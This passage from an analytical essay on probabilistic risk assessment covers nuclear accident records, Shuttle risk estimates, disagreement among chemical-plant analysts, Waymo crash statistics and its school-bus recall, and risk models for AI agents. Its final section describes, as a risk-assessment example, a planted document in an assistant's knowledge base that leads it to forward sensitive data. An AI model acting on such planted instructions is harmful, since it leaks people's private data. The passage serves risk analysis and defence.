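Leveson's side also has to concede that the traditional methods can be extended to some degree, because HAZCADS and RESHA both treat an unsafe control action as an ordinary event in a fault tree. She has written that there is no way to extend those methods to today's systems. She could answer that analysts discover nothing by building the tree, and that they lose much of the STPA's detail when they turn its results into events. "The program stops both pumps" is a single event, while the STPA behind it may contain a dozen reasons why the program would do so, each with a different remedy.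 Findings about managers and regulators have no obvious place in a fault tree of a control system, unless somebody adds a layer like Paté-Cornell's.

Her warning against attaching numbers to STPA scenarios applies to only part of this work. Comparing X with Y did not require estimating how often the software misbehaves. The owner does need that estimate to show that Y happens less than once in 20,000 times, and neither the control loops nor the fault tree can provide it.

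## Predicted risk and the accident record

A plant owner who claims that software will stop both pumps less than once in 20,000 demands can seldom wait long enough to test the claim by observation. Rae and colleagues point out that if a PRA predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that the PRA is right. A plant that averaged one accident every 1,000 years would also have a 96 per cent chance of going forty years without one.

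Testing Leveson's claim that the risk estimates are unreliable therefore requires a large fleet of similar machines or a system that fails often. Where neither is available, several teams can analyse the same plant, which at least shows whether their estimates agree.

### Counting core-damage accidents

The world's power reactors are the largest such fleet. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors that suffered core damage in 15,247 reactor-years of operation through 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Three were at Fukushima Daiichi, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany.

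Suppose a PRA had predicted one in 10,000 reactor-years, the pessimistic end of the Reactor Safety Study's range. Over roughly 15,000 reactor-years, one would expect 15,000 × 0.0001 = 1.5 accidents. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of exactly k accidents follows the Poisson distribution:

e^(−1.5) × 1.5^k / k!

Adding up the terms for eight or more accidents gives a probability of 0.00017, which would refute the prediction. But this result depends heavily on what counts as an accident.

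| Accidents counted | Number | Probability of at least that many if 1.5 are expected |
|---|---|---|
| All eight of Raju's reactors | 8 | 0.00017 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 0.0045 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 0.19 |

Raju prefers to count the Fukushima reactors separately, because each contributed its own years to the total. He is right about the rate. The formula assumes independent accidents, though, and one tsunami caused three of these. Raju himself uses Fukushima's diesel generators to show what goes wrong when analysts assume independence, and the same caution applies to its reactors. (He also ran his calculations with Fukushima as a single accident, and his conclusions survived.)

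The last row follows a count that the NRC reviewed in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). The count leaves out the smaller accidents. This is defensible because the NRC's definition of core damage requires enough harm to the fuel that a release of radioactive material could significantly affect public health, and the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted only 50 kilograms. So the world's record is either strong evidence against a prediction of one in 10,000 or no evidence at all, depending on whether the smaller accidents are counted, and reasonable people disagree about that.

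Raju tested much lower predictions. The manufacturers of three new reactor designs had claimed core-damage frequencies between one in 1.4 million and one in 10 million reactor-years. Raju first treated every possible accident rate λ as equally likely, then updated on n accidents in T reactor-years, which makes the probability of each rate proportional to λⁿe^(−λT). Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability that the true rate is as low as one in 10 million reactor-years was about 4 in 10²⁴. When he allowed for safety improving exponentially, by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors, the probability rose only to 2 in 10¹⁷.

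The result of that second calculation depends heavily on the limit of 50. If today's rate is one in 1.4 million, the limit means that the earliest reactors can't have been worse than one in 28,000, and the whole industry should have had about 0.14 accidents in its history. The manufacturers actually claim that their new designs are hundreds or thousands of times safer than the old ones, which Raju's model rules out by assumption. Still, the main evidence for so large an improvement is the PRA being tested. The accident record can't refute the manufacturers' figures for a new design, but it gives no reason to believe them either.

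Raju also looks at how the industry behaves. If there is one accident in 10 million reactor-years, insuring a reactor against $200 billion in damage, a high estimate for Fukushima, should cost about $20,000 a year. Suppliers nevertheless refused to build in India unless the law protected them from liability. Their refusal suggests that they doubted the predicted accident rate, though they might also have feared being blamed for an operator's mistakes.

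### Are past and present reactors alike?

The main reply to such counts came from Apostolakis (2014), then an NRC commissioner, in *Beware of the Assumptions*. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that the reactors are exchangeable, meaning nominally identical and run under the same regulations. The same method makes the American presidency 48 times as deadly as firefighting, because assassins killed four presidents in 211 years, but nobody thinks a modern president faces that risk. Similarly, a spacecraft that has failed once in five flights has a failure ratio of one in five whether it failed on the first flight or the last, but the difference matters a great deal to its astronaut.

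American reactors changed after Three Mile Island, as the NRC tightened its requirements for backup water supplies and relief valves and overhauled operator training. Apostolakis started the project that led to the 2016 NRC report, in which Siu and colleagues collected recent PRA results for 61 American reactors. The average estimate was one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, with individual plants ranging from about one in 10,000 to one in 250,000.

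American experience is consistent with that average. Light-water reactors in the United States had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one core-damage accident. At a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.19 and the chance of at least one is 17 per cent. But the same experience is consistent with a rate ten times as high. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no worse than one in 20,000, the country would need 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 600 years with a hundred reactors.

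Plants are not exchangeable, which is a fair objection to using the world average accident rate as an estimate for any particular plant. However, regulators change something after every major accident, so a defender of probabilistic risk assessment could always say that the earlier record no longer applies. Fixing the cause of the last accident removes only that cause's share of the total risk. The changes made after Three Mile Island, for example, did not improve the sea defences at Fukushima.

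PRA also assumes exchangeability at the level of components. An analyst estimates a pump's failure rate from data on other pumps, many of them older and in other plants, and Leveson objects to this. Siu and colleagues answer that the assumption is approximately valid for components. NRC studies support them, finding that the failure rates used in PRAs were generally consistent with later operating experience. The NRC also compared PRA estimates with experience for five types of whole safety system. The estimates agreed reasonably well for four, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Some early estimates of how often initiating events happen, which came from expert judgement, turned out to be too high.

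This is the best evidence that PRA numbers have some value, and it deserves more attention from both sides. It covers the parts of the model that operators exercise often, but not a flood that disables several systems together or a cause missing from the tree.

Apostolakis also argues, less convincingly, that PRAs "do not 'predict' the future" but inform decision-makers about what is currently known. If so, no accident record could be evidence against a PRA. Yet the NRC treats a plant change as small if it adds less than one core-damage accident per million reactor-years, and that threshold means little unless the figures give some indication of how often accidents will happen. Siu and colleagues also use the average to calculate a 5 per cent chance of core damage somewhere in the United States over ten years if nothing changes, which is a prediction in any ordinary sense. They take a more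 moderate view of global statistics, conceding that a large gap between the accident record and the PRAs should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

### Near misses as a middle test

When accidents are too rare to test a PRA's predictions, analysts can use near misses instead. Vesely and colleagues recommend checking PRAs against these near misses, or precursors. For each one, NRC analysts estimate a conditional core-damage probability, the chance that the incident would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong. An incident with a probability of 0.001 counts as a thousandth of an accident.

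A hundred copies of the plant with two pumps show what this adds. Over 50 years they would lose normal cooling about 500 times, and pump A should fail on 0.5 of those occasions. Suppose it actually failed on five. Each time, there was a chance of about 0.051 that pump B would fail too, mostly from a shared cause:

5 × 0.051 / 5,000 plant-years = 0.000051 overheatings per year

That is ten times the PRA's figure for the pumps, and with the power supply included, the plants are about four times as dangerous as predicted. There would still be roughly a three in four chance that none of them had overheated yet, so a count of accidents would probably not have revealed the higher risk.

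The analyst Gallucci applied this idea in 2012, combining the NRC's near-miss data with six actual accidents. According to Siu and colleagues, he estimated one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years for inland American plants and three in 10,000 for coastal plants worldwide. The inland figure is twice the average from the PRAs, a small difference for estimates of this kind.

The test is only partly independent, because the 0.051 in the example comes from the PRA. If the beta factor is wrong, so is the value of every near miss. *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* (Siu, Gifford and colleagues, 2018) describes another limit, which is that the NRC's calculations allow for further random equipment failures during an incident but not for a slightly worse storm. The paper reviewed ten incidents, mostly floods and storms. The highest conditional probability among the American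 ones was 0.0002, for the Turkey Point plant in Florida, which Hurricane Andrew hit in 1992. The wind damaged the chimney of a neighbouring fossil-fuel unit. If the chimney had collapsed, it might have struck the building that housed one reactor's emergency generators. A method that leaves out the worse storm will underrate the risk from storms and floods, which PRA analysts had also neglected before Fukushima.

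### The Space Shuttle's two losses

The Shuttle failed often enough for predictions of its risk to be checked directly against its record. NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights, about one in 68. Apostolakis mentions old studies that put the risk as low as one loss in 100,000 flights. At that rate, the chance of losing two or more orbiters in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

An early PRA did far better. Its analysts were 90 per cent confident that the risk of loss per flight lay between one in 230 and one in 76, which implies between 0.6 and 1.8 losses in 135 flights. This comparison slightly favours the PRA because its analysts already knew of one loss, as NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after Challenger. A fairer test excludes the first 25 flights, which ended with Challenger. For the next 110 flights, the PRA implies between 0.5 and 1.4 losses, and one occurred.

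A single loss can't show where in that range the true risk lay, and the loss would not have been very surprising at a risk of one in 30 either. But the result rules out the old figure. It also contradicts Leveson's remark that PRAs always show that the accident could not happen, since anyone who read this PRA before Columbia would have expected another orbiter to be lost eventually.

A total risk estimate can also be about right when its list of causes is wrong. Later Shuttle PRAs seemed to leave out technicians' errors, and an analyst who does that but overrates another cause may still arrive at one in a hundred. Apostolakis thinks critics should ask what NASA did with its numbers, which he says was "very little, if anything".

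Predictions for new equipment can be much further off. Raju cites Boeing's estimate that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would give off smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. The contrast with the Shuttle fits the warning about new systems in the 2002 letter by Vesely and his co-authors.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

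Chemical plants have no record comparable to either of these, so European researchers tested whether analysts agree with one another. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of their ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams of consultants, regulators and researchers assessed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams visited the site, received the same documents and agreed on some common assumptions, but each used its own methods and data.

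Six teams estimated how often accidental releases would happen. The report compares 11 releases, eight with estimates from all six teams and three with estimates from five. The table lists five of the 11 and shows where each ranks among each team's estimates, from most to least frequent.

| Release | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio | Place in the teams' orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-inch pipe breaks | Once in 1,400 years | Once in 17,000 years | 12 | 1st to 4th |
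| A truck's tank bursts | Once in 4.3 million years | Once in 670 million years | 150 | Last or next to last |
| The ship unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | 1,400 | 1st to 7th |
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | Once in 2,500 years | Once in 50 million years | 20,000 | 1st to last |
| The truck unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 | 2nd to 7th |

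ASSURANCE is probably the later of the two evaluations behind Leveson's figure of three to four orders of magnitude. The earlier one may be another European exercise, on an ammonia store, which CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists with much the same aims. For four of the 11 releases in ASSURANCE, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and for two of those by more than 10,000. For the other seven, the factor was between 12 and about 250. Leveson's figure therefore fits the four widest disagreements but is too high for the typical one, which was nearer two orders of magnitude.

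Besides disagreeing about how often ammonia would escape, the teams disagreed considerably about how far the gas would spread and whom it would harm. Rae and colleagues reviewed several exercises of this kind and report that estimates of how likely a release was to kill members of the public commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and in one case by six. Leveson therefore, if anything, understates how much the final results differed.

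The causes of the spread are surprisingly mundane. For the 10-inch pipe, one team assumed 100 metres of pipe, a failure rate of one in 10 million per metre per year, and 20 hours of use a year (out of 8,760). Another assumed 900 metres, twice the failure rate, and constant use:

100 × 0.0000001 × 20/8,760 = 0.00000002 per year

900 × 0.0000002 × 1 = 0.00018 per year

The second result is about 8,000 times the first, and only a factor of two comes from disagreement about how often pipes fail. The rest comes from disagreement about the pipe's length and how often it is in use, which the teams could have settled by measuring the pipe and checking the operating records. Lauridsen and colleagues list the same causes for pipes in general, and add that the teams used different sources of failure data and disagreed about which figures in them were relevant.

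It is encouraging that a careful reviewer could catch such differences, but a regulator who receives a single study cannot tell from the total whether the analyst assumed 100 metres or 900. Stated error margins may not help, because in an earlier European exercise on system reliability, each team's range for its own estimate was significantly narrower than the spread between teams.

ASSURANCE excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which would probably have widened the gap. But nuclear analysts share failure databases and work to common standards, so several PRAs of one reactor might agree more closely than the ammonia studies did.

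### Whether the order is more reliable than the total

Apostolakis's strongest defence is that analysts work "to prioritize the failure modes, not to produce a set of numbers". This defence does not depend on accurate totals. For instance, the list of 20 scenarios for the Shuttle's power units could be right even if every probability on it were ten times too high.

This works if the errors are all in the same direction and of similar size, but in ASSURANCE they weren't. The team that estimated a frequency of 0.00017 a year for the 10-inch pipe was about 8,500 times as pessimistic as the team with the short pipe, but 500 times as optimistic about the ship unloading arm.

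Lauridsen and colleagues nevertheless found "good consensus on the ranking" among the six teams. Their figures support this only in part. Four teams ranked the ship unloading arm first, but another ranked it seventh. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six considered the bursting truck tank least likely, yet one team gave the 10-inch pipe a lower frequency, and another put that pipe at the top of its list. A manager with money to protect only one part of the plant would have chosen a different part depending on which team the company had hired.

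The teams did agree on some important points. All of them identified the most important hazards before they calculated anything, and none of the six that estimated probabilities thought a truck tank was likely to burst. The seventh team, which counted safeguards instead, ranked a burst among the most likely events because so few separate failures would be enough to cause it. Lauridsen and colleagues object that a count of barriers must be combined with a judgement of how good each one is. That seems right, and it modestly supports estimating probabilities.

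Comparing results from the same PRA before and after a proposed change is more reliable than comparing parts of a plant. Siu and colleagues note that many of the uncertainties affect both the before and after results and largely cancel. For example, using the wrong beta factor for the two pumps hardly changes the calculated benefit of a second power supply, but it greatly changes the benefit of buying a different make for pump B, because that change works by reducing the beta factor.

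Rae and colleagues accept that a PRA with a wrong total may still help engineers set priorities, and even suggest that several conflicting studies of one plant could be worth paying for. But they object that nobody has tested whether PRA helps engineers set priorities better than a cheaper analysis without numbers does. Practitioners believe it does, but they have had no comparison group. For the Shuttle's power units, PRA produced a shorter list than the older method did, but the shorter list was not necessarily better.

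Some estimates could be tested with little effort. The most pessimistic ASSURANCE team's estimate for ship unloading arms implies that fifty similar terminals would together have a broken or disconnected arm about once every three and a half years, while the most optimistic team's implies one about every 5,000 years. A decade of pooled incident reports from those terminals would be enough to tell which estimate was closer.

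## Driverless cars: can a learned component have a failure rate?

Driverless taxis are one of the few new systems whose failure rates outsiders can check by observation, because a fleet meets pedestrians far more often than a reactor has emergencies. Waymo is the best case to examine because it publishes its mileage. Its cars rely partly on neural networks, a common kind of learned component.

As with the batch reactor's software, the only source of randomness is the situations in which the network is used. A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, so if it fails to detect a man in a grey coat against a grey wall, it will fail on that same image every time. The probability that it misses a pedestrian is the share it misses of the pedestrians the car encounters. A failure rate of one pedestrian in 100,000 therefore means little without a description of which pedestrians it covers.

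Engineers know less about the errors of a learned component than about those of hand-written code. The programmers of Leveson's batch reactor could have read the rule that froze the controls and worked out when it would be dangerous. Engineers can't tell which images a neural network will misjudge by reading its millions of parameters, so they have to run it on examples and count the errors. They can sort the errors by rain, darkness or type of object, but the cause may be something they never recorded, such as the pattern on a coat.

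### A missed pedestrian in a fault tree

Suppose the top event in a fault tree is "the car hits a pedestrian who steps into its path". An AND gate connects it to two basic events: the network misses the pedestrian, and a separate emergency brake fails to stop the car in time. The analyst assigns both events a probability for each set of conditions. All the figures here are invented.

| Conditions | Share of encounters, first city | Share of encounters, second city | Network misses the pedestrian | Brake then fails |
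|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 80 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Darkness, dry | 15 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Rain | 4 per cent | 19 per cent | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Rare object, such as a person carrying a mirror | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up the rows gives the probability of a collision per encounter:

First city: 0.00000008 + 0.00000015 + 0.000004 + 0.000001 = 0.0000052

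Second city: 0.00000005 + 0.0000003 + 0.000019 + 0.000001 = 0.0000204

The car is nearly four times as likely to hit the pedestrian in the second city, although the company changed neither the network nor the brake. The network's miss rate only doubles, from 0.00016 to 0.00033. The rest of the increase comes from rain, which both hides pedestrians and lengthens the stopping distance. An analyst who multiplied the average miss rate in the first city by the average brake failure rate would get 0.0000022, less than half the correct figure. The 1981 handbook's rule for dependent events prevents this mistake if the analyst knows that rain affects both detection and braking.

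Rare objects cause about 60 per cent of the network's misses in the first city but account for only one encounter in a hundred. A test of 1,000 encounters would include about ten rare objects and would probably produce no misses at all.

### How many miles a test needs

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability p per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough miles that a car with rate p would get through them without a fatal crash only 5 per cent of the time:

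e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p, or about 3/p

If the target is one death per 100 million miles, close to the American average, the test needs 300 million miles without a death. With one death, it needs about 474 million. Showing that the car is ten times safer than the target takes at least 3 billion miles.

City streets have their own fatality rate. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, in the places and years in which Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. At that rate of one driver per 45 million miles, the test would need about 136 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Average human drivers would also cover that distance without one about one time in three.

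By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo still considers this too few to judge deaths and does not publish them separately, but its percentages imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The mileage would be enough to show a rate below one fatal crash per 45 million miles if at most one of the three was fatal, but not quite enough if two were.

Simulation can supply more miles, but it requires another assumption, that the results carry over to real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) ran an open-source driving system, Autoware Universe, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The system crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. But the software received the true positions of the surrounding traffic, so the figure includes no perception errors. It is a rate for the planning software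 in that simulator, and the whole system could do better or worse on a real road.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison, by its researcher Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the comparison found the reduction to be largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, extended the comparison to 127 million miles.

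| Source | Waymo miles | Type of crash | Waymo's rate against human drivers' (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to December 2024 | Serious enough to report to the police | 68 per cent lower (60 to 75) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to December 2024 | Any injury | 81 per cent lower (68 to 89) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any injury | 82 per cent lower (77 to 88) |
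| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Serious or fatal injury | 90 per cent lower (78 to 100) |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82 per cent lower (79 to 85) |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Serious or fatal injury | 95 per cent lower (85 to 99) |

(The intervals in the last two rows are rough calculations from the implied number of crashes, and treat the human rate as exact.)

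Waymo employees produced most of these figures. Teoh and colleagues did not work for Waymo, although they had to use its mileage figures. Because Waymo must report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Using insurance claims avoids that judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers had.

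Three kinds of data therefore show similar results, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. This is good evidence for the analysts' reply that a system that depends on learned components can have a failure rate, one outsiders can measure and that is useful to a city.

The rate still depends on where and when the cars drive. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over all those miles. Excluding San Francisco would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 73 per cent, even though the software is the same.

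Crash comparisons also depend on the time of day, and ignoring it is unfair to Waymo. The company says its fleet does about four times the average driver's share of overnight miles, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that human drivers would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often if they drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars.

Other differences may favour the company. Almost half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so they could not correct for this. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

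Results from small subgroups are weak evidence either way. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than human drivers', but Waymo had only two crashes there. Its rate of collisions with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62 per cent lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo later counted, over five times the distance, nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

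### The stopped school buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo described what happened next in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A car would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software would wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop sign.

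This case is a strong example for Leveson, because no part broke and each feature had a sensible purpose. The car's process model wrongly represented the bus as waiting to move. An STPA analyst who went through the car's commands would probably have listed "the car stops for a school bus but drives on too soon", but listing it would not have shown that the new prediction method would cause it.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports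 that the company thought its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses, some of them after the recall, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). In one case with a different cause, described in the preliminary findings of NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still loading. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

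In a fault tree, the top event "the car passes a loading school bus" has at least two minimal cut sets. One is the false conclusion that the car is blocking the bus, and another is a wrong answer from the assistant. The recall report describes a remedy for the first, along with unspecified improvements around school buses. An analyst who drew the tree after the first incidents and asked what else could make a stopped car move would have had a fair chance of finding the second cut set.

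In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported violations had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*), so it is too early to say how many resembled the one on 12 January.

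### What the crash rate leaves out

None of the 12 cited incidents appears in Waymo's crash rate, because the cars hit nobody. By contrast, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had minor injuries, so that crash counts. (Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating.)

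The fault would not have been noticeable in the injury-crash rate even if it had caused injuries. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove about 14 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have had about nine over that distance. If one passing in a hundred had injured a child, the 12 passings would have added an expected 0.12 injury crashes to those nine, far too few to notice.

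A separate rate for school buses is much more informative. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a television station that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the figure was 3,000, there was one citation for every 1,750 encounters. The true rate of passings was probably higher, since not every passing leads to a citation. By the 3/p rule, Waymo would need about 5,250 encounters in a row without a passing to show that it had brought the rate below one in 1,750. At that pace, this would take less than two weeks.

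So engineers can test this basic event in days, whereas testing a fatality rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Waymo's claim about citations has some weight for the same reason. At 3,000 encounters a week, twenty school weeks would give 60,000, enough to support a rate below one in 20,000, at least for passings that somebody records. The defence of PRA works well here, but only after someone has thought to treat school buses as a separate case and started counting them.

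### Whether an update resets the evidence

Strictly speaking, each release is a new component, so the miles that earlier versions drove are evidence about different software. Retraining a network to fix one fault can change its output for unrelated images, and a new prediction method can interfere with an old rule about buses.

Waymo nevertheless pools data from all its software releases. It argues that splitting the record would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is a fair way to describe the fleet's record so far, but applying the pooled rate to the next release assumes that releases are exchangeable, an assumption Apostolakis rejected for old and new reactors.

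The time needed to rebuild the evidence depends on how rare the outcome is. The fleet drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. Human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, so 3/p is about 14 million miles. A new release could beat that benchmark in four weeks if it had no such crash. For a benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive for a year and a half on the same software without a death. The faulty release of August 2025 was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it.

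Waymo could therefore publish separate injury rates for short periods. The previous edition of its data covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026, so subtracting it from the latest edition gives the figures for the second quarter. The fleet had about 27 injury crashes in that quarter, where human drivers would have had about 161. The reduction of 83 per cent is almost the same as for the whole record, though late corrections to earlier months could shift the figures slightly. The argument about weak statistics still holds for deaths, but it mostly no longer holds for injuries.

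Another defence is that the record is evidence about how the company builds and checks its software. Waymo says it assesses every release against acceptance criteria before deployment, and a long run of good releases suggests that the checks work. But this evidence has to be counted in releases rather than miles. By the same 3/p rule, thirty releases in a row without a serious fault would show only that fewer than about one in ten releases has such a fault, however far the cars had driven.

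A failure rate also depends on where the cars drive, and Waymo is expanding to new places. In July 2026 it was preparing to run cars without a human specialist behind the wheel in Denver, where it snows. None of the cities in its crash comparison gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The company was also adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, and it plans to expand to London and Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

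Insurers have to set a price in such cases before they have local data. Actuaries often use credibility weighting, an average of old and new experience in which the new counts for more as it accumulates. Suppose Waymo's cars have 12 injury crashes in their first 10 million miles in Denver. An insurer that treats the record from other cities as worth 10 million Denver miles, at 0.67 crashes per million, would estimate:

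(6.7 + 12) / 20 = 0.94 per million miles

An insurer that treats it as worth 100 million would estimate:

(67 + 12) / 110 = 0.72 per million miles

Choosing between 10 and 100 million means judging how much driving in Denver resembles driving in Phoenix, and no amount of further driving in Phoenix would settle that.

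## Language models and AI agents in risk models

Waymo can count school bus encounters because a car has one job, which engineers can divide into situations. The same language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, may summarise a contract for one customer and write software for another. An AI agent is a language model that has been given tools, such as a web browser, and works through a task in many steps. The analysts' replies are harder to sustain for such systems than for any pump or car, because nobody can list beforehand all the situations an agent will meet or everything it might do in them.

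### Hazards listed by ability instead of by part

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) keep the name of PRA but change its starting point. Nobody can easily divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers can with the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore consider a fault tree of component failures inadequate for AI, which concedes a good deal to Leveson.

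Their framework starts instead from four kinds of "aspect": capabilities (what the system can do, such as planning), domain knowledge (what it knows about risky subjects such as biochemistry), affordances (its means of acting, such as access to the internet), and impact domains (what could be harmed, such as people's privacy or the economy). Each kind branches into narrower groups and finally into single hazards. These hazards are only examples, and assessors must add those that fit the system they are assessing.

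To find these, assessors imagine one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also look at pairs of aspects, since skill at planning may be harmless until the system gets access to a bank account. For each aspect, they consider harm from both incompetence, such as a flawed forecast that misleads a financial firm, and competence, such as a very convincing fraud.

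Hazards from competence matter most for the dispute with Leveson, because no part fails and the system succeeds at something its owners do not want. The analysts' reply that PRA can represent accidents without a component failure therefore holds for language models. But Wisakanto and colleagues had to give up the habit Leveson objected to, which was asking how each part could fail.

### One planted document

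A hazard becomes a pathway when assessors trace it from the system to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers.

| Element of the pathway | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base |
| Hazard close to the source | Someone supplies a document with misleading data or instructions |
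| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | The assistant retrieves the document during routine work and acts on it |
| Hazard close to the harm | The assistant forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

They put no numbers on this example, but their method is to estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, over a fixed period. Suppose that in one year somebody plants such a document with probability 0.1, the assistant stores it half of the time, it later acts on a stored document 30 per cent of the time, and the company's other safeguards miss the transfer 20 per cent of the time (all invented):

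0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.003

The assessor then puts 0.003 into one of nine likelihood bands, LL-0 to LL-8, most of which are a factor of ten wide. It falls in LL-6, which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Severity has six bands, from HSL-1, which starts at one death or $10 million of damage, to HSL-6, which starts at 500 million deaths. A breach that costs $50 million is in HSL-1. A table converts the two bands into a risk level between 0 and 9, in this case 3.

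If planted documents are ten times rarer than the assessor thought, the likelihood drops to LL-5 and the risk level to 2. Bands are a sensible response to poor data because a tenfold error usually moves the result by only about one level.

The workbook that implements the framework is an early version, and its likelihood table contains mistakes. One of its examples for band LL-6 is throwing a double six three times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 47,000 and belongs two bands lower. The bands for two poker hands, a straight flush and four of a kind, are swapped. Probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion have no band. These mistakes are easy to correct, but assessors without data will rely on the examples.

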